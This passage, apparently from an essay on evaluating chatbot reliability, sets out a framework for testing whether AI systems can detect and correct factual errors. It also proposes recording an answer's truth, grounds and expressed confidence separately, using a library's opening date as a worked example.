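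Suppose two chatbots both answer "1917" on Sunday, with identical citations to a county register. On Monday the county corrects the register to 1911. On Tuesday the chatbot that searches the current register answers "1911", while the one that uses last year's copy still answers "1917". Reynolds proposes an experiment much like this. Testers update the record for some questions but not others, and compare a system that has a frozen copy with one that has a live connection.

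Having a live connection isn't enough for what he calls corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. He requires five features, which can each be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- Target access: the correction to the register can reach the system.
- Detectability: the system can notice that its answer conflicts with the register.
- Independence: whatever checks the answer doesn't just repeat the error that produced it.
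- Attribution: the conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- Effective uptake: the system can change its answer for the better in time.

A system can have the first four and still fail. Reynolds describes a thermometer whose monitor correctly reports that its readings have drifted, but the people in charge ignore every alert.

Testers can easily overestimate how independent a checker is of the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and two checkers each judge 80 of those 100 answers correctly. The first checker, which comes from the same family as the model, passes 15 of the wrong answers and objects to 5 right ones. The second objects to 16 right answers but passes only 4 wrong ones, so it catches 16 errors instead of 5. Reynolds therefore wants testers to measure how often a checker shares the model's errors and how often it objects to correct answers.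 The check that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model judges two of its own replies, has little independence.

His account predicts that each addition to a system will help with some questions and not others:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Recent or obscure facts that someone has recorded | Questions that need a new observation or measurement |
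| Comparison of several answers from one model | Consistency between its answers | Facts that none of the answers had access to |
| Training on people's preferences | Conversational manner | Accuracy, unless the raters can check the facts |
| Images | Recognising what is in view | Precise measurement |

Reynolds suggests a medical experiment to test the first prediction. Half the questions ask for recommendations that appear in published guidelines, and half require a current measurement from a particular patient. Testers give the model document retrieval, a measuring tool, or both. Retrieval should mainly help with the guideline questions, and the measuring tool with the patient questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against his distinctions.

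These tests would be informative, but he hasn't yet reported results from real systems. He has designed simulations, which can show whether his analysis would detect an advantage but not whether one exists. He also concedes that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more relevant information, predicts the same result in the medical experiment. So his account has to predict results for new combinations of systems and tasks better than the simpler theory does, or lead to better choices about what to add. If it succeeds, it may also ease the generality problem, because testers could group answers by the routes that produced them.

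Reynolds's approach is also less useful for judging a single answer than for choosing a system for a type of question, because it concerns what a system is able to correct. A chatbot with a live connection to the register can still guess, and a model without one can have excellent grounds for a fact that hasn't changed for centuries.

### Recording truth, grounds and confidence separately

None of these tests measures warrant on its own, but a tester can combine them by recording whether each answer is true, what grounds it had, and how confidently the chatbot stated it. Ideally, she should assess the grounds before she learns the right answer, because knowing that an answer is wrong can bias her toward judging its grounds poor.

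Take the reply "The library opened in 1917", with a link to the county register. The results in this table are invented.

| Entry | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds: support | Opens the link | The register exists and gives 1917 |
| Grounds: quality | Compares 100 other entries with original documents | 98 are right |
| Grounds: dependence | Changes the date on the page, then removes it, with ten runs each | The answer follows the new date in all ten runs; without a date, the chatbot declines to give one in nine |
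| Expressed confidence | Reads the wording | A flat statement, without a hedge |
| Truth | Consults the library's own history | False; the library opened in 1911 |

The answer had adequate grounds, and a flat statement seems acceptable for an everyday question when the source is right 98 times in 100. For a legal dispute about the building, the chatbot should have mentioned that it had consulted only one record. This was a failure of truth, so the remedy is to correct the register or have the chatbot check it against a second source. Right-or-wrong grading would have scored the answer 0, or −3 with a penalty of 3 for errors. A developer who saw only those scores might have trained the chatbot to abstain even when it had a dependable source.

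The tester shouldn't add the entries together, because she again couldn't tell from a single total which of them was at fault. She should also be able to record the grounds as undetermined. If the chatbot had answered "1917" even after she removed the date, it might have guessed, or it might have learned the year in training from a text that repeated the register's mistake. She could then ask it for the dates of other libraries in the county without giving it a page to consult. If it got most of them right, she would have some reason to think it had learned the dates. If it got most of them wrong, she should treat "1917" as a guess.
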